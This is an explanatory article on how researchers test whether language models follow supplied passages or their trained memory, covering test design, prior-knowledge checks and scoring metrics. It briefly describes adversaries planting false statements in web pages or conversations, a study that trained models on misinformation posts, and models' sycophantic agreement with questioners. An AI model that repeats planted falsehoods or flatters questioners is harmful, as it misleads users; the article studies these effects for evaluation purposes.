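# Measuring How Language Models Weigh Context Against Memory: Fabricated Facts and Realistic Misinformation

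## What a test of context reliance consists of

A test of context reliance measures how a language model answers a question when the accompanying text contradicts what it learned in training. The tester picks a question, adds a passage that supports a different answer from the one the model would give without it, and checks which of the two answers the model gives. This matters in practice because many products feed documents to a language model, and those documents may be more recent than its training data, or wrong.

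### Two sources for one answer

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which fragment of a word is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting billions of numbers inside it (its weights, or parameters) so that its predictions improve. The model also learns facts this way. For example, the weights shift until "Paris" is the likely continuation of "The capital of France is", without anyone entering that fact directly. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can answer from its trained weights, without being given any text to consult.

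The other source is the context, meaning the text supplied with a question. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents from the web as context. None of this changes the weights, so if the tester removes the passage and starts a fresh session, the answer again depends on the weights alone.

A language model draws on both its context and its parametric knowledge in a single computation. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes the roles of the two as "ambiguous and opaque". When the two sources agree, researchers cannot tell from the answer which one the model used, so they look for cases where the sources disagree, or create them. A context-memory conflict is a case in which the context supports a different answer from the model's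 parametric knowledge. Xu and colleagues distinguish it from contradictions between documents in the same context and from contradictions inside the weights, which appear when a model answers the same question differently depending on the wording.

### How the two come to disagree

The most common reason a model's memory conflicts with its context is that the memory is out of date, because the weights stop changing when training ends. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* that the main phase of training alone takes months, so some facts go out of date before it ends. The training text also spans many years, and Li and Goyal (2025) note in *Memorization vs. Reasoning* that training favours the most frequent fact, which may not be the latest. For example, a minister who served for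 eight years appears in far more text than a successor three months into the job.

An out-of-date answer does not prove that the newer fact is missing from a model's weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) collected cases where an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) gave the old fact although it could demonstrably produce the new one. Putting a date in front of the question led the model to give the newer fact in 61 to 81 percent of these cases.

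Training can also leave errors that have nothing to do with age. *ConflictBank* (2024), a benchmark for studying conflicts, lists false information in datasets as a cause, along with facts that have changed and words with several meanings. Conflicts over word meaning are often only apparent. For example, a question about Georgia the country and a passage about Georgia the American state do not contradict each other. *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a set of questions built around real disagreements, adds popularity and disputability as sources of error, since a model may have seen an obscure fact too rarely to learn it, and people give different answers to some questions. Kortukov and colleagues also mention that most organisations adapt a general model to their own work, which may require facts far from anything in the training text.

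In all of these cases a good document would correct the model's answer, but a bad one would make it worse. Xu and colleagues describe adversaries who plant false or misleading statements in conversation with the model or in web pages that a search will later return. A model that accepts these statements passes them on to the next reader.

Both kinds of document reach models mostly through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a user asks a question, a search component finds the best-matching passages in a collection of documents, such as the web or a company's own files, and puts them into the language model's context. The model then writes its answer with those passages in view. The operator can update the system by changing the documents, without retraining the model, and the answer can point to its source. Because the model's weights stay the same, Xu and colleagues call conflicts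 in RAG inevitable.

Some conflict between context and memory is inevitable, but it does not occur every time. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took claims that professional fact-checkers had examined and paired them with evidence from the web, most of it from ordinary search engines. They first had the models judge each claim with no evidence, then compared that verdict with the evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, 58 percent of the passages that supported a claim contradicted the model's own verdict. In CounterFact, a popular test set of fabricated facts, the figure was 97 percent. Even the 58 percent overstates how often conflict occurs, because it excludes the many passages that took no clear side and so could not contradict the verdict.

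### The five parts of a test

Nearly every test in this literature has the same basic structure. An item about the inventor Nikola Tesla, from Kortukov and colleagues, illustrates each part of it.

1. Find the prior answer. The tester asks the question closed-book, that is, without any passage. Asked what disease Tesla contracted in 1873, the model answered malaria. This step belongs to each model separately, because a passage that contradicts one model's answer may agree with another's.

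2. Supply a passage that conflicts with that answer. Here it was a real text about Tesla's return to his birthplace, Smiljan, where he caught cholera, spent nine months in bed and nearly died. Many other teams write a false passage or edit a true one. Either way the conflict has to be genuine: the researchers threw out items where the model's first answer was merely vaguer than the passage, or one of several correct ones.

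3. Ask the question again, this time open-book, with the passage in the context. Small choices of wording count for a good deal here. "What disease did Tesla contract?" and "According to the passage, what disease did Tesla contract?" are different requests, even if a cooperative reader of this passage would answer both with the same word.

4. Score the answer. The researchers sorted answers into three bins: the model gave the correct answer from the passage, it kept its prior answer, or it moved to something else that was wrong. Context reliance is how often, or how strongly, the answer follows the context when the two conflict.

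5. Infer something about the model from the score.

The last step makes the largest inference from the least evidence. Kortukov and colleagues say that a "knowledge update" has taken place whenever the answer changes after the model sees the context. In their notation, with f for the model, q for the question and c for the context, that is f(q) ≠ f(q, c). The formula compares two answers, and only the name "knowledge update" implies that the model's knowledge changed. This distinction hardly matters to someone running a RAG system on trustworthy documents, who wants the answer "cholera" however the model produces it.

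Longpre and colleagues interpreted the opposite outcome with equal confidence. When their models repeated an answer from training despite an altered passage, they called it over-reliance on memorized information and concluded that such models are unlikely to trust search results over their own memory. But the scores don't directly measure trust, just as they don't directly measure knowledge. A model could repeat its answer for other reasons, such as the altered passage being absurd.

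### Four kinds of passage

Whether a model should follow the passage depends on what the tester put in it. The table compares four kinds of passage. The outdated article is an invented example, and the other three come from published work.

| Kind of passage | What it contains | Answer from memory | Answer that follows the passage | Is following it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity | "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917" | Germany | Taiwan | No, for a question about the war; yes, for a question about the passage |
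| True correction | Tesla caught cholera in 1873 | Malaria | Cholera | Yes |
| Outdated fact | A 2021 newspaper article that names Boris Johnson as British prime minister | A later prime minister | Boris Johnson | No, for a question about today; yes, for a question about 2021 |
| Myth in circulation | Facebook posts with an inflated count of arson arrests in the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 | The lower, true count, if the model has it | The inflated count | No |

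The Taiwan sentence comes from Longpre and colleagues, who made passages by replacing a name in a real text with another of the same type. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model answered Germany. Although this is correct, they scored it as a failure because the passage gave Taiwan as the answer. A component meant to report what documents contain is of little use if it answers from memory instead, especially when the documents are newer than the memory. But someone asking the same system a history question would want the correct answer, Germany.

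In experiments, *Task Matters* (2026) found that supplying a rationale or repeating material made models rely more on the context. This improved their performance on tasks that the context alone could settle but worsened it on tasks that required parametric knowledge.

The Tesla example avoids this difficulty because the passage is true and the model's memory is false. The correct answer is "cholera" whether the question is about Tesla himself or about what the passage says.

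An outdated passage was true when its author wrote it, and the error comes from reading it as current. The right answer therefore depends on when the passage was written, what time the question concerns, and whether the model can find out either. The model's memory can also be the outdated source. If a model trained on text that ends in 2021 is given a 2026 article, the article correctly updates what the model learned in training. A test that reports only how often models "follow the context" on changing facts will mix these two cases unless it records which source was older.

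Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on the bushfire posts in *Misinformation Without Triggers* and did not supply them as context. A tester could use the posts as passages, though, and a model that followed them would be wrong. Besides differing in plausibility from the Taiwan sentence, the posts were written for other people to read, and their falsehood is not confined to a single word that a tester could swap back. After training on the false posts, models asserted that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the inflated count. The misleading wording about arrests had this effect even when the count in the training text stayed at 24, so a scorer who checked only the number would have missed it.

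Myths also complicate the first part of the test. A false claim that has spread online is quite likely to be in the training data too, so a model may already repeat the myth when asked closed-book. In that case the post agrees with the model's memory, and the fact-checker's article conflicts with it.

Collecting real-world passages also brings in some that don't settle the claim. Hagström and colleagues assembled 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources, with 5,490 pieces of evidence, and had people annotate each piece's stance on its claim. About half of what the search engines returned took no clear position or was insufficient to decide the claim. Their prompt let a model answer "True", "False" or "None", and they expected "None" for these passages. A fabricated passage almost never calls for "None", because its author wrote it to support a particular answer.

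Researchers have hardly explored when context should overwrite parametric knowledge, according to Augenstein (2025) in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote lecture on her group's research.

### What a matching answer can mean

If a model that would otherwise answer Germany sees the altered passage and answers Taiwan, the test counts the answer as following the context. The score does not show why the model gave that answer. Most of the dispute over these tests is about the reason, for which there are three possible explanations.

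Belief updating means that the model now treats the claim as true, and that this affects more than its answer to the one question asked, such as what it later says about the war's other participants. Playing along means that the model answers within the premise of the passage without treating it as true, as a reader does when answering questions about the plot of a novel. Copying means that the model answers with words from the context that fit the question, regardless of what it would otherwise treat as true.

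Sometimes the tester openly asks for the second of these. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gives models a false premise to reason from and requires them to set aside what they learned about one entity while still using what they learned about others, so overriding memory is correct. With an ordinary passage and question, the tester doesn't tell the model which kind of answer to give, and a single reply of "Taiwan" is compatible with all three readings. Telling them apart takes further questions, such as those in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which checks whether a model uses a supplied falsehood in later reasoning and whether it cites the prompt as the source.

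## Checking what the model knew beforehand

A passage contradicts what a model knows only if the model had a different answer before it saw the passage. Suppose a tester asks who directed an obscure film and supplies a sentence that names the wrong director. One model knew the right name but gives the one in the sentence. Another never learned who directed the film, so it also gives the name in the sentence, as most users would want. The test scores both as following the context, although only the first model went against what it knew.

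A model's own mistakes can also remove the conflict between context and memory. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, which Otto Preminger produced. A passage altered to name Ransohoff would have agreed with the model's answer.

### Known and unknown questions

The usual remedy is to separate the questions the model already knows from those it doesn't. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) defines a question as known if the model answers it correctly without context, and unknown if it does not. Under the paper's criteria, an ideal system gives the true answer to both kinds when it has the original passage. When it has an altered passage, it gives the altered answer to both, on the principle that relevant context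 should always take priority (a debatable rule when the passage is false). When the passage is missing or irrelevant, it still answers known questions correctly, but it answers unknown ones wrongly or says that it cannot answer.

An irrelevant passage is also a useful control. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites experiments in which six models dropped their trained answer in more than 60 percent of cases when any text, relevant or not, came before the question. If unrelated text can displace an answer, a tester cannot attribute every changed answer to the contradiction.

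The split works only for questions that make sense on their own, such as "Who is the current president?" Shaier and colleagues therefore left out question sets with questions like "What did the narrator mean?"

"Known" here means correct, but a test of conflict needs a settled answer, right or wrong. The Ransohoff answer counts as unknown even if the model gives it every time, as do questions on which the model has no idea. Xie and colleagues kept such wrong answers, reasoning that the weights store them too, and Kortukov and colleagues built their whole test from them.

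### From assumption to repeated questioning

The weakest check is to assume that the model knows a fact because it is well known. Shaier and colleagues' survey found that most studies used whole question sets without separating what the model knew from what it didn't, and that one team treated the original passages as known. The assumption often fails even for recent models. PopQA is a set of questions about films, books, people and places, some famous and some obscure. When Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 of its questions with no passage, GPT-5.5 answered 62 percent correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 52 percent and DeepSeek V3 40 percent. The scoring could miss short surnames, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

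Longpre and colleagues did check what their models knew, but with the passage present. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the unaltered text. A model that has just read that the United States declared war on Germany can take "Germany" from the passage, so a correct answer does not show that it knew the answer beforehand. They had some reason to expect the models to remember the answers, since part of their test reused questions they had trained the models on. The evidence for memory is weaker for questions whose answers never appeared in that training.

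If every mention of Germany in a passage is changed to "Taiwan" and the model still answers "Germany", the answer must have come from its weights, so the model already knew it. If the model answers "Taiwan", that answer alone doesn't show whether it set aside a remembered answer or never had one.

Many studies check what a model knows by asking each question only once, closed-book. This removes questions the model gets wrong because it doesn't know the answer, but not those it guesses correctly. A model that has never seen the name of a small Brazilian town can still guess that the residents speak Portuguese. Some evidence suggests that single answers are fairly stable, though. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) had GPT-3.5-turbo answer 600 randomly chosen questions three times and found that most of the repeated answers were nearly the same. But that was one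 model, now old, and some of its answers did vary.

Xie and colleagues asked the model for an answer and the background that supported it. They used a second program, trained to judge whether one text supports another, to check whether the background supported the answer. They then asked the question again with that background as the only evidence in the prompt. Between 0.7 and 16.6 percent of answers changed, depending on the model and the question set, and the researchers discarded those items because the model might have had competing answers.

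An item that fails this check is informative, but a model can pass just by following the passage it wrote. Language models write fluent support for wrong answers too. The one that chose Ransohoff, for example, added details about his production company. The repeated question comes with this supporting passage, and the same study found that models mostly follow a single coherent passage, whatever it claims.

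*Task Matters* starts from questions with at least two acceptable answers, shows the model each candidate, and asks in several wordings whether it is correct. A question stays in the test only if the model accepts the same candidate every time and rejects the alternative. The rejection matters because a model that accepts both "fishing" and "engineering" as a village's main occupation has no single answer for a passage to contradict.

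One weakness of yes/no questions is that models tend to agree with whatever the questioner proposes, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Task Matters* acknowledges that varying the wording reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and calls the questions that pass its filter a "conservative lower bound" on what the model knows. A model that says yes to everything fails the filter even on facts it knows.

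The models sometimes gave different answers in another format. When the team gave Mistral-7B multiple-choice questions and told it to use its own knowledge, it chose the answer it had supposedly endorsed only about 63 percent of the time, even with a supporting passage. Trouble with the format may explain some of the shortfall. The main trends held when the team repeated its analysis on the questions that the models had answered perfectly with a supporting passage.

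*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026), a later paper with the same first author, counted a question only if the model's answer in its own words matched the one it chose from a list. For harder questions that need research, the paper took the model's closed-book answer and then asked the model to verify it.

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) checked each fact with a pair of yes/no questions. The model had to say yes to "Is Paris the capital of France?" and no to "Is London the capital of France?". They used pairs because models tended to answer no, and a model that always says no would get every question like the London one right but fail every pair. A model answering at random would still pass about a quarter of the pairs. The check also tests recognition, which is easier than recall. Given an obscure novel and two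 possible authors, a model may pick the more plausible name even if it could not have produced either name itself.

The checks so far only determine whether to keep or drop a question. A tester can also measure the model's confidence, either by asking the question many times with some randomness and counting the answers, or by reading the probability the model assigns to each answer. Companies often hide these probabilities, so *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses agreement between samples instead. In its example, a model asked which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics answered St. Louis in 28 of 32 attempts, or 87.5 percent, and the paper classes the fact as "Highly-Known".

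Other studies would label the same result differently. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) counts a fact as highly known only if the model gets it right under every prompt, so St. Louis would drop to "MaybeKnown". *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) sets the cut-off at an average accuracy of about 80 percent, with some tolerance, and also requires stable answers. Two studies that report results on well-known facts can therefore be using different sets of facts.

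The lower cut-off is also a choice. *FAITH* (2026) treats six samples without a correct answer as a sign that the model is unlikely to have the knowledge. A model with an even chance of answering correctly would miss all six only one time in 64, but a model that answers correctly one time in five would miss all six about a quarter of the time. So the rule detects the absence of reliable knowledge, but it can easily overlook weaker knowledge.

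Counting correct answers also doesn't show how the other answers are distributed. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that splits its answers 45, 45 and 10 percent between three options with one that splits them 60, 20 and 20. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out answers are, is about 1.37 for both, even though only the second model has one clearly most common answer.

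To tell such cases apart, Xiao and colleagues sampled 100 answers over 20 paraphrases of each question. They then used statistical tests to check, in order, whether the model mostly refused or answered outside the options, whether it seemed to guess evenly, whether some answers were more frequent than others, and whether one answer was more frequent than all the rest. They sorted each question into one of five groups: consistently correct, consistently wrong, split between answers that include the correct one, split between wrong answers, or no knowledge. Among nine models from 2024 or earlier, consistent answers were more common than split ones.

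A plain known/unknown split does not separate out the questions the model consistently gets wrong. A possible drawback is that the method puts a question in the "no knowledge" group whenever the test cannot rule out that the model is guessing evenly among the answers, so with few samples, a weak preference would end up there too.

### What lucky guesses do to a score

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions correctly closed-book. On 50 of them, its answer stays the same however the tester asks. The other 50 are lucky guesses, which is plausible because a model that guesses on 200 four-option questions will get about 50 right. The tester then shows the model a contradicting passage for each of the 100 questions and measures retention, the share of questions on which the model keeps its prior answer.

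| Prior answers | Number | Kept against the passage | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Lucky guesses | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All correct answers | 100 | 45 | 45% |

A tester who checks only one closed-book answer reports 45 percent and concludes that the model usually follows the passage. Removing the guesses raises the figure to 80 percent and reverses the conclusion, although the model's behavior is the same.

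Guesses can also distort comparisons between models. If a share *s* of the correct answers is stable and the rest are guesses, measured retention is 0.8*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*). A second model with the same retention rates for stable answers and guesses, but with 70 stable answers in its 100, would score 59 percent. It would seem more resistant to context than the first model only because it knew more of the answers beforehand.

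An imperfect check corrects part of the error. If the tester asks every four-option question twice and guesses again succeed one time in four, about 12 of the 50 guesses remain and retention is roughly 66 percent. This assumes the second guess is independent of the first. With randomness switched off, a model will normally give the same guess to the same prompt, so the tester has to change the wording or the order of the options.

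This effect varies across real models. Jeripity Venkata reminded each model of its closed-book answer and then gave it a contradicting sentence. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence on 83 percent of the questions it had answered wrongly and 57 percent of those it had answered correctly. The pooled figure was 70 percent, which understates how firmly the model held its correct answers. For GPT-5.5 both figures were about 98 percent, so separating the groups would have changed nothing. Wrong answers are not the same as guesses, but the comparison shows that filtering matters only when a model treats settled and unsettled answers differently.

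### How often a fact appeared, and in how many versions

Two facts can both pass a closed-book check even though the model learned them differently. Jeripity Venkata separates parametric strength, which is how often a fact appeared in training, from parametric uniqueness, which is whether it appeared in one consistent version or several competing ones. The length of the Nile is strong but not unique, because a great many texts mention it and their figures differ. The director of a forgotten film may be weak but unique, because the few texts that mention the director all give the same name.

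Usually only a model's developers can count how often a fact occurs in its training text, so the study uses indirect measures. It estimates strength from monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, and uniqueness from the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It treats fewer edits as a sign of one settled version. The two measures had almost no correlation across the 450 PopQA subjects (r = −0.002).

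The strength of a model's prior knowledge predicted its resistance to the passage, but mainly when the model had first answered the question in the same conversation. When the models were given only a contradicting sentence and the question, four of the five followed the sentence at least 94 percent of the time, for famous and obscure subjects alike. After answering first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence on 95 percent of the questions about the least-viewed subjects and 72 percent of those about the most-viewed. For Llama 4 Maverick the figures were 85 and 54 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed.

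Uniqueness did not improve the prediction once the analysis included strength. This conflicts with an earlier result from *DYNAMICQA*, in which edit counts predicted the response to context better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata attributes the conflict to the questions in the two datasets. *DYNAMICQA* includes facts that change or that people dispute, so a high edit count reflects real instability. PopQA consists mostly of settled facts about creative works, where edit counts reflect the habits of Wikidata's editors. If this explanation is right, strength is the better predictor for stable facts, and uniqueness may be the better one for changing facts.

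The study did not test the second half of that claim, because it included no changing facts of its own. Its measure of uniqueness is also coarse. For a question about the father of the American senator Rand Paul, for example, it counts every edit to Paul's entry, not just those about his father. A null result from this measure is weak evidence that uniqueness does not matter.

A more direct approach is to ask the model. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses a closed-book prompt that tells the model to state every value it recalls if reputable sources disagree. The answer also affects what counts as a conflict. If a model has learned several lengths for the Nile, a passage that gives one of them agrees with part of what the model learned and contradicts the rest, even if the model would have given a different figure first.

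### What filtering costs

Because each model knows different things, filtering questions by what a model already knows gives each model its own test set. The filter in *Task Matters* left 177 questions for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, and 7,250 for GPT-5.2. Xie and colleagues kept between 3,787 and 9,544 PopQA questions per model, and Kortukov and colleagues kept between 14 and 82 percent of their questions, depending on the model. In the test by Du and colleagues, the best models passed more than 30,000 of 65,778 items and the worst passed 383. Du and colleagues dropped the worst model and one other from their analysis.

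A difference between two models may therefore come from the questions as much as from the models. The tester can restrict the comparison to questions that both models passed, but then the weaker model limits the size of the test, and the remaining questions mostly cover widely known facts.

A strict filter can also exclude every question. Sun and colleagues have no results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their controlled questions because the model showed no strong belief on any of them. This doesn't necessarily mean the model knew little, because the questions came from collections with conflicting answers, and a model that treats both answers as plausible will fail a filter that requires it to settle on one.

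The surviving questions are unrepresentative in other ways. Before testing any model, Du and colleagues removed facts with several correct answers, digit-only answers, or very long answers. This makes scoring cleaner, but people often look up prices, dates and policies with exceptions in a company's documents. They also tend to search for things that neither they nor the model already know.

Filtered and unfiltered scores measure different things. In the invented example, 80 percent describes how the model treats knowledge it really has, which is what a study of conflict needs. Someone about to connect the model to a document collection may care more about the 45 percent, or an even lower figure that includes the questions the model got wrong, since users will ask those too.

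The wording of the probe affects which items pass. In 2023, Xie and colleagues discarded the PopQA questions that a model answered with "Unknown", which were 11 percent for ChatGPT and 0.5 percent for GPT-4. The remaining questions therefore depend on how readily a model answers "Unknown", and a prompt that encourages guessing would change the selection again.

Checking what the model knows can also change the test result. In the experiment by Jeripity Venkata, GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting sentence 98 percent of the time when it saw the sentence alone, but 84 percent of the time when it had first given its own answer earlier in the conversation. It still followed the sentence 98 percent of the time when it was told in a single message what it had previously said. A tester who checks prior knowledge and then shows the passage in the same conversation is therefore measuring whether the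 model abandons an answer it has just given. To measure the effect of the passage alone, the tester has to run the check in a separate session.

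## How answers become scores

After the closed-book check, a tester has two answers to each question, the model's prior answer and the one it gave with the passage. To turn thousands of these pairs into one score, the tester must decide which answers count as the same and which to leave out. Teams that decide differently can give the same model different scores.

### Context, memory and other

The usual method sorts open-book answers into the same three bins as the Tesla test: context, memory and "other". In the Taiwan example, "Taiwan" counts as context, "Germany" as memory and "Japan" as "other".

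Longpre and colleagues reduced the three bins to one number, the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = memory / (memory + context)

In their 2026 yes/no test, Du and colleagues used the context-following rate:

context-following rate = context / (context + memory)

If the two measures use the same bins, they always add up to 1, so they carry the same information. Both ignore the "other" answers. The context-following rate therefore estimates the conditional probability that the model follows the context, given that it follows either the context or its memory.

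A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes when the model is given the passage. If the model has a settled prior answer to every question, the flip rate is (context + other) / all answers.

In the following invented example, two models each answer 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Context answers | 60 | 30 |
| Memory answers | 20 | 10 |
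| Other answers | 20 | 60 |
| Memorization ratio | 25% | 25% |
| Context-following rate | 75% | 75% |
| Flip rate | 80% | 90% |
| Share of all answers that follow the passage | 60% | 30% |

The models have the same memorization ratio, although Model B follows the passage half as often. Model B has a higher flip rate because it abandons its prior answer more often. This makes it look more responsive to the passage, but its new answer is usually one the passage doesn't support.

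One reason to leave out the "other" answers is that refusals and garbled replies reveal little about which source a model prefers. Including them in the denominator would also make a model that often garbles its replies look unwilling to use the context. But some "other" answers are caused by the conflict itself. Longpre and colleagues read 40 "other" answers that followed ordinary name swaps, and in 19 of them the model had made up an answer that was not in the passage. Publishing all three counts lets readers see how much a ratio leaves out.

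Paired yes/no questions also leave some answers out of the rate. In the 2026 test, after a false claim that London is the capital of France, a model had to deny Paris and affirm London for the pair to count as context. If it said yes to both, the pair counted as neither context nor memory and was excluded from the rate, even though the model had accepted the false claim.

### Scores that use probabilities

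The bins record only the model's answer. Suppose a sentence naming French as the official language of Brazil lowers the probability of "Portuguese" from 95 to 55 percent. The model still answers "Portuguese," so the bins show no effect.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that use the probabilities of all possible answers. The persuasion score measures how much one context *c* moves the answers to a question *q*:

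ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) · ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ], summed over all answers *a*

Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer when the context comes before the question, and p(a | q) is its average probability over all the contexts in the test. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is measured in nats, and zero means the context made no difference.

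The susceptibility score measures how easily contexts in general move the answers to that question:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) · ψ(c, q), summed over all contexts *c*

This average equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the model's context reduces uncertainty about the answer.

In an invented example, a test has two equally likely contexts, one naming French as the official language of Brazil and the other naming Portuguese. After either context, the model gives the named language a probability of 90 percent and the other language 10 percent, so each language averages 50 percent across the two contexts. The persuasion score of each context is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The susceptibility score is also about 0.37 nats, against a maximum of about 0.69 for two equally likely answers.

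The true sentence and the false one get the same score because the measure captures how far a context shifts the model's answers from a baseline, but not in which direction. The baseline is an average over contexts, not the closed-book answer, so a sentence that repeats what the model would have answered anyway can still score as persuasive. Adding other contexts to the test would also change both scores, and the 2024 paper lists this dependence on the sample as a limitation.

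The team tested the scores on Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, using 122 kinds of fact and 600 contexts for each. They also compared the scores with the bins. For 59 percent of the open questions, contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that left its original answer in place. This was true for only 34 percent of the yes/no questions, so the two methods agree loosely at best.

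Susceptibility was also related to the memorization ratio, but not linearly. Subjects with a high ratio had low susceptibility, while the susceptibility of those with a low ratio ranged from low to high. Du and colleagues explain that a changed answer can come with a large or small change in uncertainty, depending on how confident the model was initially.

Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, added the missing direction. Their targeted persuasion score (TPS) measures whether a context moves the model towards a target that the tester chooses, written σ:

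TPS = W( p(· | q), σ ) − W( p(· | c, q), σ )

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total penalty for turning one distribution into another by moving probability between answers. The tester sets the penalty for each move. The first term is the model's distance from the target without the context, and the second is its distance with the context, so a positive score means the context brought the model closer to the target.

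In the simplest version, called BasicTPS, the target is a single answer and moving probability to it always costs 1. The distance is then 1 minus the probability of the target answer, and the formula reduces to a subtraction:

BasicTPS = p(target | c, q) − p(target | q)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If the sentence about French raises the probability of "French" from 5 to 45 percent, the score is 0.40, even though "Portuguese" is still the more likely answer.

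Other versions take account of how close answers are to each other. For film ratings from 0 to 9, the distance between two ratings is their difference divided by 9. If the target is 9 and a review moves a model from certainty in a 3 to certainty in a 7, the distance to the target falls from 6/9 to 2/9, which gives a score of about 0.44. BasicTPS would be zero, because the model still gives no probability to a 9.

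Nguyen and colleagues gave ten reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative, to Qwen-2.5 models of four sizes, and varied the position of the negative review in the list. The score showed that this review had the most influence at the beginning or end, a pattern that did not appear in the ratings the models gave.

TPS needs a finite list of possible answers, so it suits ratings and multiple-choice questions better than free text. To save computation, both teams also looked only at the next token, the first word or word fragment the model would write. Competing answers such as New York and New Orleans could begin with the same token, in which case its probability would not separate them. A higher probability for "French", like a matching answer, could come from the model believing the context or just copying it.

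### The same answer, opposite marks

A tester has to decide what the model should have done with the passage before calling a score good or bad, and researchers have made opposite choices.

Faithfulness tests check whether an answer sticks to the supplied text. One such test, FaithEval, has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes FaithEval, its counterfactual part requires the model to answer from the false passage alone and ignore what it learned in training. *Context-DPO* (2024) introduced ConFiQA, a faithfulness benchmark whose passages have false names or values in place of the real ones. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) used ConFiQA and compared each answer with the one in the passage the model saw, so when the passage was false, only the false answer counted as correct.

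Robustness tests reverse this scoring. In *RECALL*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT insert errors into descriptions of historical events and scientific terms. One passage names FC Barcelona as the winner of the 2017–18 Champions League, which Real Madrid won. The model chooses between the true answer and the planted one. Choosing Barcelona counts as a failure in *RECALL* but would pass a faithfulness test.

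RECALL's main robustness measure, the misleading rate, is a flip rate restricted to questions that the model first got right:

misleading rate = (right without the passage, wrong with the altered one) / (right without the passage)

On questions about events, the rate was between 81 and 85 percent for four open models from 2023. One of them, Llama 2 13B, answered 62 percent of the questions correctly with no passage, 97 percent with the true passage and 13 percent with the altered one. Someone testing faithfulness would read the 13 percent as a success rate of roughly 87 percent.

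The misleading rate also includes questions that a model first answered correctly by guessing. If Llama 2 either knew an answer or guessed evenly between the two options, about three in five of the correct closed-book answers used to calculate its 85 percent rate were guesses.

A writing task in RECALL makes the choice of standard look more doubtful. Models received a structured record of an event, with one entry altered, and were asked to write it up as a paragraph. Between 85 and 92 percent of the altered details reappeared in the text, which the researchers counted as a failure. But most people who ask a program to write up a record want it to keep what the record contains. A model that silently replaced entries from memory would do that job poorly, even if it was sometimes right.

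Even within a robustness test, the right behaviour can differ from one question to the next. RECALL has a second set of questions in which the passage contains an error but still gives the correct answer. When Liu and colleagues told the models to trust their own knowledge in a conflict, average accuracy on event questions rose from 14.2 to 16.7 percent where the passage's answer had been altered, but fell from 90.8 to 86.6 percent where it was intact. In one case, the passage gave the wrong dates for the trial of Joan of Arc but correctly named Pierre Cauchon as the judge. With the added instruction, ChatGLM2 switched from Cauchon to a man the passage didn't mention.

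Prompts written to protect models from false text set the same priority. One in *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark for these conflicts, tells the model that its own knowledge "takes precedence over the provided context". A model that obeyed it would score poorly on FaithEval. Longpre and colleagues used both standards in one paper. They treated a high memorization ratio as over-reliance on memory when the swapped answer was plausible, and as possible protection against misinformation when it was nonsense.

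If the correct behaviour isn't stated, a context-following rate of 75 percent only describes what the model did with a particular set of passages. It can't be used to rank models, because some readers will want a higher rate and others a lower one, but it can still show that changing the wording or source affected the answers.

Some tests specify the expected behaviour for each item. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) sorts disagreements among search results into types, including misinformation. A judge model then decides whether a response follows the behaviour expected for that type. A separate check determines whether the response contains the correct answer, since a response can contain it and still handle the conflict badly.

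### Misread answers

All of these scores assume that the tester has sorted each answer correctly. Most tests use a program to sort answers, and the strictest method, exact match, accepts an answer only if it equals the expected one after minor clean-up. Longpre and colleagues found that exact match put "the astros" in the "other" category because the expected answer was "the Houston Astros". Of the 40 "other" answers they read from tests with ordinary name swaps, three were variants of the original answer and five were variants of the substitute.

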